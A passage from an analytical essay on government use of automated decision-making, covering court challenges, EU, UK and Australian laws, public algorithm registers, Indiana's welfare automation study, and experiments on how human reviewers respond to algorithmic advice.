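An ordinary claimant could not easily have brought any of the five cases alone. Legal Aid represented the disabled people in Arkansas, Bauserman sued on behalf of a whole class, and organisations brought the other three. Only about 100 of the roughly 8,000 people in the Arkansas programme had approached Legal Aid within a year, though not all 8,000 had lost hours. Litigation can also be expensive for the winners. After a case that had lasted almost two years, the Hague court ordered the Dutch government to pay €3,250.51 towards the claimants' costs, including €1,900.50 for lawyers. In Spain, an appeal court ordered Civio to pay towards the government's costs, and the Supreme Court later left each side to bear its own.

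Still, the courts held these governments to account by ruling against them. The judges could mostly rely on familiar law about public notice, fair hearings, privacy and access to information, so nobody had to wait for new laws on algorithms. One ruling in Arkansas could stop the formula for the whole state, which no single appeal against a nurse's decision could have done.

But people had already lived with the consequences. A court can order back pay or damages, but it can't give a disabled person the help with washing that she missed in 2016. Partly for that reason, the Arkansas judges granted an early order and did not make the claimants go through the department's own appeals first. Such orders may be the most useful thing courts can offer, provided they cover more than the seven people who sued.

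### Reasoning that never reaches the file

In all five cases, the challengers knew that something was missing, whether a public notice, a hearing, a reason or a piece of code. The judges in The Hague could count the government's silence against it. A court has more difficulty finding a fault when the file looks complete.

Eli Talbert (2026), in *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules*, argues that this may be happening in American disability cases. Officials who make the first decision on a claim must use a program called the Electronic Claims Analysis Tool, or eCAT. It takes them through the five steps in the regulations, with screens and required fields to complete. It then produces a standard explanation, which becomes the agency's official account of the decision and an important part of the record for any judge who later reviews it.

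Regulations may allow an official to decide a claim by either of two lines of reasoning, while the official's program offers only one. If the official follows that one and refuses the claim, the explanation won't mention the other, so a judge may assume that the official considered it and found it unhelpful. The claimant can't dispute the official's reasons for rejecting the other line of reasoning, because the official never considered it. Talbert thinks that such a design choice can work as a binding rule for every case, and that agencies should sometimes have to put it through public rulemaking.

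His main evidence about eCAT is a message that the Social Security Administration issued with version 9.0. By his account, the agency changed the program so that officials could no longer "inadvertently" use Medical-Vocational Rule 204.00 to direct a decision. It did not amend the regulation. This is good evidence that the agency can change how officials apply a rule by changing the software, but not that it blocked a legitimate argument. The word "inadvertently" suggests that the agency was trying to prevent a mistake, and if using the rule that way was legally wrong, the change made decisions more lawful.

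In Talbert's other example, Immigration and Customs Enforcement, the agency that detains immigrants, removed the option to recommend release from its risk assessment tool. He cites a study estimating that releases fell by half. He concedes that this is the stronger case, because the agency removed an outcome and not just a way of reasoning towards one. Such a change is also easier to detect, because lawyers can notice that the tool has stopped recommending release and researchers can count releases before and after.

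The rest of the argument about eCAT is inference. Talbert does not identify a claimant who lost because the program left out a permitted argument, or estimate how many there might be. A claimant who appeals can presumably still put the missing argument to a judge, particularly if she has a lawyer who knows the regulations. Paper forms also steer officials towards some reasons and away from others, and an official with a blank page can forget an argument. Researchers could test the claim by giving the same files to two groups of trained officials, one using eCAT and one writing freely, then asking independent lawyers which permitted arguments each group left out.

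Talbert's remedy is modest enough to be worth trying before anyone has run such a test. He wants agencies to disclose which options a mandatory tool offers and in what order, and to consider public notice and comment when a change would substantially limit the reasoning available or shift the outcomes. He doesn't ask them to publish source code. The seven people in Arkansas learned of the new formula because their hours fell, but a disability claimant has no comparable way to notice that an option was missing from an official's screen.

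## What new laws and government plans change

Most of the people who beat governments in court relied on laws not written with software in mind. Legislatures have also passed rules specifically about automated decisions. Some give people a right to reasons or to a human decision, while others make it easier for agencies to automate. An Australian law of August 2026 does a little of both.

### Europe's right to a human decision

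Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the EU since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. A computer may still decide alone if the person explicitly consents, if a contract makes it necessary, or if a law authorises it. In the first two cases, the person can give their view, contest the result and demand that a human intervene. Governments mostly rely on the third exception, which requires the authorising law to contain "suitable measures" of protection but doesn't list them. A parliament that wants to automate benefit decisions therefore has considerable freedom to decide how much protection claimants get.

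An agency might also try to avoid Article 22 by having an official sign whatever the computer proposes. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sells banks a score for how likely a person is to repay a loan. Someone who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had reached the score, and SCHUFA answered that the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant couldn't get an explanation from either company, because the bank didn't know how the score worked and SCHUFA could say the decision was the bank's.

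The same reasoning could cover a fraud score that officials almost always follow. But a claimant would have to show how heavily officials rely on the score, and the agency holds that evidence. A score that only selects a file for checking, as the Dutch childcare model did, is harder to cover because the refusal comes later and for other reasons.

In February 2025 the court also strengthened the right to an explanation, in a case where a phone company had refused an Austrian woman a contract worth €10 a month. It held that she was entitled to a clear account of the procedure actually applied to her data, and that a formula would not have been enough. If a company claims trade secrecy, a court or regulator must see the material and weigh the company's interest in secrecy against the person's right to an explanation.

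The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk, including those that public authorities use to grant, reduce or reclaim essential benefits. Article 14 requires suppliers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, watch for automation bias, and disregard or reverse a result. Article 86 lets a person seriously affected by a decision ask the agency for a clear explanation of the AI's role and the decision's main elements. Neither article would have stopped Robodebt, because the Act's preamble excludes software that only executes rules written by people, such as Robodebt's rule of dividing a yearly income by 26.

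These duties were due to apply to benefit systems from 2 August 2026. Six days before that date, an amending law took effect that postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. People probably can't use Article 86 until the new dates either, because it covers only high-risk systems. The delay doesn't remove any right people were already using, and the GDPR still applies, but agencies have another 16 months to buy systems that nobody had to design for oversight. For systems already in use, the Act as passed in 2024 gave public authorities until August 2030 to comply.

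### Britain's shift from permission to objection

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with provisions that took effect in February 2026. An organisation no longer needs to qualify for one of the three exceptions to let a computer make a significant decision, unless the decision uses sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnicity. It must tell people about the decision, let them comment on and contest it, and have a person intervene if they ask.

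The new rule changes less than it seems to for someone refused a benefit, because the government could already authorise automation by law. The main difference is that an organisation previously had to justify automating, whereas now the person affected has to object afterwards, so a right to human intervention on request doesn't help people who never object.

The British Act counts a decision as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it, and ministers can specify by regulation what is meaningful. Parliament has to approve these regulations but can't amend them. A strict definition could protect people better than the old wording did, but under a loose one, an official who clears a case every few seconds could count as meaningful human involvement, and the people whose cases he clears would lose the safeguards.

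### Computers and "evaluative determinations" in Australia

Australia's National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS) pays for support for people with permanent and significant disabilities. In August 2026 Parliament expressly empowered the agency that runs the scheme to let computer programs make "evaluative determinations". According to the Australian Parliament's *Revised Explanatory Memorandum* (2026), making such a determination means exercising a discretion, making an evaluative judgement or forming a state of mind, such as being satisfied that a claim is valid.

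Before a program can decide cases, the agency's chief executive must publish an instrument that lists circumstances the program can check objectively and the result that must always follow from them. For example, the program might approve a claim for equipment that costs less than a set amount, is on an approved list and fits the person's plan. A human decides any case outside the listed circumstances. Because the listed circumstances must always lead to the same result, the law lets the agency turn parts of its discretion into rules more than it lets a computer exercise judgement.

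The Act lists four sections of the NDIS legislation that the agency may automate. Three concern payments, including a new section on maximum prices. The agency already uses software to help handle many of the more than 660,000 claims it receives a day, so Parliament was partly authorising existing practice. The fourth, section 33, deals with what goes into a person's support plan. The memorandum gives only one reason for including it, to sort supports into standard groups, but the Act lists the whole section. The minister can add more sections later. The agency is considering automated checks of age and residency, and it expects computers at least to assist officials with a new way of setting budgets.

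People keep any existing right to have a decision reviewed on its merits. The chief executive can replace a computer's decision with a human one and backdate the new decision, and the agency's annual report must include information about these replacements. This is more than the home care system offered, where officials couldn't say how often anyone had questioned a result. Any notice of a decision that the law already requires must now mention that a program made the decision.

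According to the Australian Parliament's memorandum, however, a decision stays valid even if the agency fails to give that notice, or if the chief executive fails in the duty to take "all reasonable steps" to ensure that the program acts lawfully. If an untested program wrongly rejected claims for a month, a person could still argue that her claim was good or that the rejection broke some other rule, but she couldn't have the rejection overturned just because the program was untested. The government argues that doubt about the validity of thousands of daily decisions would disrupt payments to people who depend on them. That worry is fair, but the rule leaves little penalty for breaching the scheme's main duty.

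Ed Santow, a former human rights commissioner, said that automated NDIS decisions would be harder to review, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. He seems to be wrong about formal rights of appeal. His objection is stronger if it means that people have fewer grounds to challenge the process, and perhaps no separate notice that a program was involved.

The Ombudsman commented on the bill while he was still investigating home care. In his submission, *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment*, Anderson (2026) welcomed the safeguards but warned that "legislated requirements alone cannot guarantee" fair and lawful administration. He added that the power to replace a wrong decision doesn't relieve the agency of its duty to run a lawful system. He gave his evidence when discussing another part of the bill, which turned payments into debts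 if people failed to keep records. His office regularly finds that agencies themselves fail to keep proper records after years under a legal duty to do so. He had also finalised 1,733 complaints about the disability agency in 2024–25, the second-highest number for any federal body.

Parliament now requires the agency to tell people that a debt exists and why, give participants 28 days to respond, and explain a decision to recover the money, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026). These rights would have helped Robodebt's victims. None of the Senate's amendments changed the automation rules, although the House had earlier required the agency to publish each proposed instrument seven days in advance.

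The bill passed on 19 August 2026 and became law the next day, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Introduction into parliament*. The automation part, which took effect a week later, gives the agency the power to use automation. The agency's published instruments will show how it plans to use that power, but not whether the program follows them or whether the official who receives the remaining cases has time to read each one.

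| Law | Reasons | Human decision | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Explanation of the procedure actually applied | Required, with three exceptions | May 2018 |
| EU AI Act (benefits) | AI's role and main elements of the decision | Overseers must be able to reverse a result | December 2027 |
| UK Act of 2025 | Information about the decision | On request, afterwards | February 2026 |
| Australian NDIS Act | Published rules; some notices mention the program | For cases outside the rules | August 2026 |

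### A federal framework without a bill

The Australian rules apply only to the NDIS. After Robodebt, the government agreed in 2023 to consider a consistent legal framework for automation, Brookes reported in *Govt urged to act on automated decision-making reform*. A public consultation ended in January 2025, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025). On 20 July 2026 ministers again announced a framework. Rowland, Wells and colleagues gave it one sentence in *AI Consumer safety priorities*, promising to "better regulate" automated decisions in federal agencies but setting no date. Another minister spoke of a code of practice, according to The Nightly's *AI used in public service and federal agencies faces new rules*, so it isn't clear that the result will be a law.

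In September the Attorney-General's spokesperson said consultations were continuing, according to Kate Chaney's *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care* (2026). Chaney, an independent MP, had just introduced her own bill. As described in The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt*, it would require agencies to disclose automation, let humans override high-risk decisions and give people a fast review. The government is unlikely to support it, and OPAX's tracking page, *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026*, records no vote. The framework therefore remains a plan more than three years after the royal commission reported, while the power to automate NDIS decisions became law three months after it was introduced.

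From 10 December 2026, organisations will have a general duty to describe in their privacy policies the kinds of decisions their programs make and the personal information those programs use, according to techpartner.news' *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies* (2026). These descriptions could help a journalist or a charity find a system, but a claimant won't learn from them why her claim failed.

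### Plans to go further

In April 2026 the United Arab Emirates announced that AI agents would run half of its government services within two years. Ramos, a former UNESCO official, and Stojmenova Duh, a former Slovenian minister, call the plan reckless. They quote its description of AI as an "executive partner" that decides and executes in real time, and they object that the government will judge ministries by how quickly they adopt it. Their warning that accountability erodes through "a series of procurement decisions" fits much of the evidence from elsewhere. However, none of the scandals they cite involved AI agents, and they blame a self-learning system for Dutch losses that came mainly from strict recovery rules.

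So far the Emirati plan is only a target, and "half of services" is ambiguous because renewing a fishing permit and deciding a residency case may each count as one service. The country also has no competitive national elections. Its federal council is advisory, and the rulers choose half of its members and select who may vote for the rest. Automation therefore can't weaken electoral accountability there, though it could still make life worse for a migrant worker who needs to reach an official. The plan is better evidence of what governments want to buy than of democratic decline.

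Albania holds competitive elections. In September 2025 its prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as the minister responsible for public procurement, and said it would make tenders free of corruption. Diella was introduced earlier that year as an assistant that helped people obtain official documents on the government's website. Since September, parliament has been shown a video speech by Diella, and Rama has announced 83 digital assistants for his party's members of parliament. There is little public evidence that Diella has awarded any contracts. The president's decree made Rama legally responsible for Diella, so parliament has a person to question. People still have to write the specifications for tenders, which leaves room for corruption. In December 2025 prosecutors had the head of the state agency that developed Diella placed under house arrest on suspicion of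 rigging tenders.

The American pilot has had less attention than Diella and affects patients directly. Medicare, the public health insurance mainly for people over 65, began testing the WISeR model in six states in January 2026. Private companies use AI to help judge in advance whether Medicare should pay for certain treatments that officials think doctors overuse, such as electrical nerve stimulators and some knee surgery. A doctor can skip this step, but a reviewer then checks the claim before Medicare pays. Only a licensed clinician can refuse payment, and patients keep their right to appeal.

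Medicare pays these companies a share of the spending they prevent, adjusted for measures such as the quality of their reviews. If the share were 10 per cent (an invented figure), refusing a $5,000 treatment would earn the company up to $500 and approving it would earn nothing. Australia gave its private debt collectors a similar incentive under Robodebt. The clinician's signature is a weaker safeguard when the company that employs her earns more from refusals. Nobody can tell from the contract terms whether the companies refuse care that patients need. Medicare would have to publish refusals and successful appeals, and somebody would have to follow the patients who gave up.

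### When a parliament removes the safeguard

A defender of these laws can object that they are democracy at work, and in the NDIS case the objection is a good one. A program that makes decisions under legislation needs express legal authority, according to the Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026), so Australian ministers had to publish a bill, defend it before a Senate inquiry and accept amendments. The Parliamentary Library's *National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026) reports that the wider reforms are meant to reduce spending growth by A$37.8 billion over four years. Voters can judge that choice at the next election. If every reduction in procedure counted as democratic decline, no parliament could choose shorter hearings to get faster decisions without being accused of weakening democracy.

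Some decisions, however, affect whether later voters can judge the government at all. A new majority can restore a payment that Parliament cut, because the people who lost it know. But if Parliament lets an agency stop giving reasons, the next majority may never learn that there is something to restore. In *Democracy and Distrust* (1980), the American legal scholar John Hart Ely made a similar distinction for judges, arguing that courts should mostly leave policy to elected politicians but protect the channels through which voters can change it, and watch for majorities that shut out minorities. The NDIS has about 774,000 participants, under 3 per cent of Australians, so they can't easily defend those channels by voting. In Peterson's model, a well-meaning majority may also be building the system for a successor with other intentions.

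By this test, the NDIS law is mostly acceptable. It keeps appeals, makes the agency publish its rules, and requires an independent reviewer to examine how the reforms affect appeal rights. (That review starts in October 2027 according to the memorandum, but in 2029 according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026).) The removal of the home care override is less acceptable, because ministers removed this check without a vote on that question and for months withheld from the public the equations that might have shown whether it mattered.

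The larger risk in the NDIS law is what ministers may add to it. Either house of the Australian Parliament can veto the instrument that opens a new section to automation, so the Senate could block it alone, which it could not do over home care. But the Senate cannot veto the instruments that contain the decision rules. Senators can therefore stop a program from determining who is eligible for the scheme, but if they allow it, the chief executive writes the rules and has to give only seven days' notice.

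## What audits, public registers and enrolment data show

Inquiries and lawsuits begin with people who already know that something has gone wrong, but researchers can examine a group of agencies or systems whether or not anyone has complained. Most of the recent studies of this kind look at what governments disclose about their software. Evidence on what happens to claimants is scarcer, and the best comes from Indiana almost twenty years ago.

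### What 23 Australian agencies disclosed

In October 2025 the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), which oversees freedom of information, identified 23 federal agencies with legal authority to automate decisions. OAIC staff then checked what each agency had published, much as a curious citizen might. They searched its website for phrases such as "automated decision", and read its AI transparency statement and its plan for publishing information (*Automated decision making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act*, 2026).

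Four agencies (17 per cent) disclosed that they automated decisions. Nine (39 per cent) mentioned automation without confirming that they used it, and ten (43 per cent) did not mention it. None had published a policy on when or how it automates decisions, although the Robodebt royal commission had recommended plain-language explanations on agency websites.

The 19 agencies were not necessarily hiding anything, because an agency may have the power to automate and never use it, and OAIC did not ask them whether they did. OAIC counted two agencies where outside sources suggested undisclosed automation, though its agency-by-agency results seem to show three. One was a regulator whose website said it did not use AI in decisions without human oversight, but whose online portal calculated fees automatically. The website's statement can still be true because a fee calculator isn't AI, so OAIC wants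 agencies to list simple calculators as well as machine learning.

The four agencies that did disclose included the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing, which runs the home care assessment tool. Its web page gave basic information and a few brief examples. OAIC rated this "positive practice" but found that none of the four clearly explained how they used automation. The Ombudsman's report on the home care tool showed that a family could still be unable to check a decision, even though the department was among the most open in the sample.

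Under Australian law, an agency that fails to publish a rule it should have published must not disadvantage someone who could lawfully have avoided the disadvantage by knowing about the rule. A claimant might use this unusual protection against a rule hidden in a program, but she would have to discover the rule first. The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC) concedes that its guidelines had never told agencies to disclose automation. It has since drafted new ones, according to the Law Council of Australia's *Consultation on Part 13 of the FOI Guidelines*.

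### Canada's register of 409 systems

Canada published a federal AI register in November 2025. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 entries, which came from 42 of more than 200 federal organisations. Each entry has fields such as the system's purpose, users, data sources, developer and results.

One researcher coded the entries using a three-part framework: the software, the bureaucracy around it, and the discretion of the officials who use it. The other researchers discussed and revised the codes. The team also recorded omissions, such as an entry that described a system in full operation without mentioning that it could be wrong. They did not measure how closely independent coders would have agreed, so their counts of the register's fields are more reliable than their judgements about its language.

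Agencies use 86 per cent of the systems internally, and the entries mostly describe technical capabilities and time savings. They rarely explain how staff learn to interpret the results or recognise a failure. One system identifies employment insurance cases where recalculating would change nothing. If it is wrong about a case and nobody recalculates, the claimant may miss out on money without knowing she was owed it.

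Das and colleagues call this "visibility without contestability". The criticism is fair for only some of the register. Only 21 per cent of the systems, or about 88, are listed as using personal information (another 24 per cent don't specify their data), and people don't need a right of appeal against a program that transcribes meetings. Staff may also have been trained even where an entry doesn't mention it, because the study looked only at the register and not at the offices whose systems it lists.

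### An explainable system that applicants could not understand

Canada's immigration department has published much more about the software that sorts applications for temporary resident visas. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) compared the official impact assessment and a peer review with what applicants wrote on Reddit.

The system has several safeguards that critics often request. It uses a decision tree, a sequence of simple tests that a person can follow. Reviewers suggested trying more complex methods, but the department kept the decision tree because the alternatives would be harder to explain. The system can find an applicant eligible, but only officers can refuse one, and the department withholds the system's analysis from them so that it cannot sway them. The department rated the system's effect on people's rights and freedoms as "little to no impact".

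The researchers collected 3,227 posts from five immigration forums and used software to group them by topic. Only about 5 per cent were about these visas. In those posts, applicants tried to work out the criteria by comparing cases. One described a friend who had applied for a visa to change planes in Canada during a layover of about four hours. The friend had reported C$1,500 for the stay and received a letter refusing the visa because his finances were insufficient. The other users could only guess what would have been enough. A pregnant woman whose parents had already been refused asked whether to apply again before the birth or wait, in case another refusal damaged their chances.

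None of this shows that the software caused anyone to be treated badly. People who post on Reddit are not a representative sample of applicants, and they could not tell what role the system had played in their cases. The refusals were human decisions. Some of their generic wording may have more to do with Chinook, a separate spreadsheet tool that officers use to summarise files. Lawyers have criticised the standard refusal texts used with it, while the department says Chinook isn't AI and makes no decisions.

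The comparison is still useful because this is close to a best case for explainability. An auditor could learn a good deal from the published documents, but they don't explain why an officer refused a particular applicant. The system's main effect on people it does not approve may be a longer wait, which the impact assessment covers in little detail.

### A Dutch caseworker's final say

Dutch municipalities were early adopters of algorithm registers. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) examines an unnamed city's register entry for Avola, a rule-based system that applies welfare law and recommends whether someone is eligible. The entry stresses that Avola makes no automatic decisions because a caseworker has the final say.

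The researchers asked municipal staff, ombudsman staff and members of civil society organisations to map how the system worked and mark what the entry left out. One participant pointed out that the entry could not show the conditions in which caseworkers make decisions. A caseworker who departs from Avola's recommendation must write a justification, which quality-control staff check. Someone with a full caseload may find it easier to agree with the recommendation, even without automation bias.

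The entry also recorded that the city had assessed the risks to privacy and fundamental rights, but gave only a "yes" for each. The city let the researchers read the rights assessment, and they found no evidence of violations but also no error rate. When asked on the form how it measured errors, the city answered that they were "so marginal that no number can be attached". Complaints go back to the caseworker handling the case. If nobody collects them centrally, the city could correct mistakes one claimant at a time without noticing that the same faulty rule had caused them all.

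That failure is hypothetical. De Troya and colleagues did not identify anyone whom Avola had wrongly refused, and their eight participants included no caseworkers or claimants. They also cite earlier research which found that filling in registers disciplines agencies, because staff have to find out which systems they run and what could go wrong. This may be a register's most useful effect, even if few citizens read it.

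### Why seeing a system is not enough

Suppose a woman loses a benefit and finds the agency's software listed on a public register. She knows that the agency has the program, but not whether it processed her case or how it assessed her circumstances. Even if she learns this, she still needs someone who is required to hear her objection and able to change the decision.

*Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) explains part of this gap by distinguishing an agency's duty from a right that the affected person can invoke. North Carolina's framework for government AI directs agencies to notify people whom AI may affect, but states that it creates no enforceable right. If an agency forgets to notify someone, a supervisor can complain, but the framework gives that person no claim.

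American federal policy has changed in a similar direction. Agencies have had to keep inventories of their AI since December 2020. A 2024 memorandum added requirements for notice, an opt-out, human review and appeals. Its replacement in April 2025 kept the inventories, human oversight and appeals but dropped notice and the opt-out. Someone may now be able to appeal a decision without anyone having to tell her that AI was involved in it.

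Gaikwad and colleagues analysed 49 governance documents from 19 states and interviewed nine members of North Carolina's AI council, so their study covers the rules and the people who write them, but not claimants' experience. Ordinary benefits law may entitle claimants to a hearing and reasons for a decision even where the AI policy does not. North Carolina's July 2026 plan assigns officials and dates to the missing protections, some of which may become binding.

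Registers are more useful to journalists, charities and auditors, who know what to ask next. Civio could request BOSCO's source code only because it knew BOSCO existed. Disclosure can therefore strengthen oversight of government as a whole while doing little to help someone contest a single decision.

### Indiana's natural experiment

People with good legal rights still need time and energy to use them. In *Administrative Burden* (2018), the public policy scholars Pamela Herd and Donald Moynihan divide the burdens of dealing with the state into three kinds: learning what is available and how to get it, complying with demands for forms and documents, and bearing the stress or stigma. They argue that governments can use these burdens to make policy without openly debating it. Economists disagree about whom the burdens deter. People with little need may decide that a benefit isn't worth the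 trouble, which would leave more for others, but the neediest may be the least able to cope.

Indiana provided an unusually good test. In December 2006 it gave IBM a ten-year, $1.3 billion contract to help run its welfare services. Claimants who had dealt with a local caseworker would now use a website or a call centre. The state introduced the system in three waves between October 2007 and May 2008, then halted the rollout in January 2009 because the system was working badly. By then it covered 59 of the state's 92 counties.

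Wu and Meyer (2023), in *Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs*, used records on nearly 3 million recipients to compare the two groups of counties. The automated counties were poorer and more rural, so comparing enrolment directly would have been misleading. They compared changes over time instead, with an equation that in simplified form is

log(*y*) = county + month + *β* × *D* + population controls.

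Here *y* is the number of recipients in a county in a given month, *D* is 1 once the county has automated and 0 before then, and *β* is the effect of automation. The county term accounts for lasting differences between counties, such as poverty, and the month term accounts for anything that affects the whole state, such as a recession. In an invented example, enrolment rises from 1,000 to 1,100 in the other counties but falls from 1,000 to 935 in the automated ones. Automation has then left enrolment 15 per cent below the 1,100 it would otherwise have reached.

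The comparison works only if the two groups would have changed in parallel without the rollout. Their enrolment in food assistance had done so for the 18 years before it, which makes the assumption credible. Wu and Meyer excluded the two most populous counties because they were too unlike the rest.

| Programme | Renewal | After one year | Three-year average | After six years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
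| Food assistance (SNAP) | Every 6–12 months | −15% | −10% | −3% (not significant) |
| Cash assistance (TANF) | Every 6 months | −24% | −19% | No difference |
| Medicaid | Every 12 months | −4% | −3% | −2% |

Cash assistance, which families had to renew most often, lost the most people. To check whether this was because its recipients were already worse off, Wu and Meyer looked separately at people who had been receiving all three benefits. Over three years, their enrolment fell by 11.5 per cent in cash assistance and 4.2 per cent in food assistance, and hardly at all in Medicaid. The same people kept one benefit and lost another, which suggests that the programmes' renewal procedures explain most of the difference.

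Renewal had become much harder. Claimants reached a different operator each time they called, and had to submit documents again because the new system did not accept the paper copies already on file. A single missing document could end a claim. The notices did not specify what was wrong, so people often could not tell what to dispute. One woman missed her renewal interview because she was in hospital with terminal cancer. She called to explain, but still lost her benefits.

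The system also put off different people at different stages. Better-off applicants for food assistance were more likely to give up, and new enrollees in automated counties had incomes about 9 per cent lower than the comparison would predict. The people who left the programme, however, were needier, with incomes about 8 per cent lower, and were 5 per cent more likely to have a disability in the household. An official who looked only at everyone still enrolled would have seen a slightly poorer group and might have concluded that the benefit was reaching the right people.

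The study is strong evidence that this reform reduced enrolment, though the Medicaid result is not statistically significant under a stricter method that allows for neighbouring counties sharing the same shocks. It is weaker evidence about software, because Indiana outsourced the work, moved it from local offices to call centres and changed how documents were handled all at once, and state officials still made the final eligibility decisions. Some of the people who left may no longer have qualified, since reducing fraud was one of the state's aims, but this explanation is less convincing because those who left were unusually poor.

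Indiana halted the rollout after 15 months and ended IBM's contract before the end of 2009. In that sense accountability worked fairly quickly. Four years later, Medicaid enrolment in the automated counties was still 2 per cent lower.

### A city that stopped its own system

Amsterdam's experience is more encouraging. The city developed Smart Check to select welfare applications for closer investigation, and tested it for bias before using it on anyone. An early version wrongly flagged too many migrants, so the developers adjusted its training data. The city also consulted outside experts and a council representing benefit recipients, which opposed the project. In a 2023 pilot on real applications, the model was biased against Dutch nationals and women instead and did not clearly outperform the existing process, so the city dropped it. In 2025 MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and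 Trouw published a detailed account, after the city gave their journalists extensive access.

The city stopped Smart Check without any claimant having to sue. It could do so because it had measured errors by group, which the officials responsible for Avola had not done, and had piloted the system before relying on it. Written rules would have made this kind of test even easier. Smart Check shows what a willing government can do, but a less willing one could have skipped the pilot or withheld the results.

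### The comparison nobody has made

These studies mostly measure what agencies disclose or how many people receive a benefit. Few researchers have compared how often people appeal and how often agencies correct their mistakes before and after automation. Australia's home care figures come close to such a comparison, but the government changed the whole programme at the same time as it automated.

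A staggered rollout like Indiana's would allow a cleaner test if the state also recorded appeals, corrections and how long each correction took. Counting appeals alone could mislead, because they might rise due to more errors or a better online form, so someone would also have to recheck a random sample of refusals. In a hypothetical case, clerks wrongly refuse 1,000 people and appeals correct 50 of those errors, while the new system wrongly refuses 2,000 and appeals correct 80. The agency could truthfully announce that it had corrected 60 per cent more errors, even though the share corrected had fallen from 5 to 4 per cent and the number uncorrected had risen from 950 to 1,920.

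## Experiments on officials who review machines and citizens who assign blame

European and British law entitle many people to a human decision or a human review, and Australian senators want to restore home care assessors' power to overrule their software. These safeguards depend on people noticing when software is wrong and correcting it. Researchers can test whether people do this by giving them faulty advice and recording how they respond. They can also test whether voters still blame a politician who can blame a computer, though there is less evidence on that.

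### Reviewers who correct the wrong cases

*Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) reports a less obvious problem than the common worry that reviewers will approve whatever is on the screen. In the experiment, 292 people, just over half of them students at the technical university ETH Zurich, predicted how American pupils had ranked in a national maths test. Participants saw nine facts about each pupil, such as family background and favourite subject, along with a prediction from a statistical model or another person. One group had to submit that prediction unchanged, while the other could adjust it.

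The reviewers adjusted 63 per cent of the predictions, so they were not approving them automatically. But their changes made the results slightly worse. The average error was 18.0 percentile points, compared with 17.4 in the group that could not intervene. Reviewers were also less likely to adjust predictions that were badly wrong. They changed 60 per cent of those that were off by at least 26 points and 64 per cent of the rest, and they made smaller changes to the worst ones.

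The reviewers' task was very hard to do well. They had the same nine facts as the model, so nothing on the screen showed when a pupil had done far better than those facts suggested. They also never learned how their earlier corrections had turned out. The experiment is a fair test of officials who can only check a result against the data that produced it, but not of officials who can also phone the claimant.

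The timing of a machine's advice also affects how well people catch its errors. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) gave 150 people in Spain short criminal cases with witness statements. A fictitious AI system also assessed each defendant's guilt and was wrong in one case out of three. On the case it got wrong, 66 per cent of the people who judged before seeing its assessment were correct, compared with 37 per cent of those who saw it first. A second experiment, with 260 people and clearer evidence, found a difference in the same direction.

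Asking officials to write down their own view before they see the computer's may not protect them from its mistakes. When participants who had judged first saw the mistaken assessment and could revise their answer, 43 per cent were still right. That was not significantly better than the 34 per cent at the same step in the group that had seen the assessment first. Of all participants, 17 per cent fully accepted the wrong assessment, so about 45 per cent retreated to a "medium" probability of guilt. Seeing the assessment first also helped people when it was correct, and hiding it would remove that benefit.

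Ben Green and Yiling Chen ran some of the early experiments of this kind in 2019, asking members of the public to predict defendants' behaviour. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on judges and risk scores, reports that participants who saw an algorithm's prediction were more accurate than those who did not, but less accurate than the algorithm alone. Agudo and colleagues add that participants were more willing to follow the algorithm when it rated a black defendant as high risk or a white defendant as low risk.

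### Civil servants after a scandal

*Selective adherence* means following advice mainly when it fits a stereotype. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested for it in the Netherlands in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023). Participants received a prediction about a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. In the first study, 605 people followed an algorithm's prediction no more readily than the same prediction from a human expert. In the second, 904 people were more willing to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, and the source of the prediction again made no difference.

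The third study repeated the design with 1,345 civil servants and found neither automation bias nor selective adherence. It took place shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suspect that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but nobody had run the test on civil servants before the scandal, so their training might explain the result equally well. If the scandal does explain it, the effect may fade as people forget. Comparing trust in a machine with trust in an expert also cannot rule out that people trust both too much.

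*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) offers some support for training. In its experiment, people at the US Military Academy were less prone to automation bias than the general public. The paper also warns that correcting automation bias doesn't automatically correct algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is good. Some failures also start with senior leaders rather than the person at the screen, as with Robodebt's manual step.

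### Judges who go their own way

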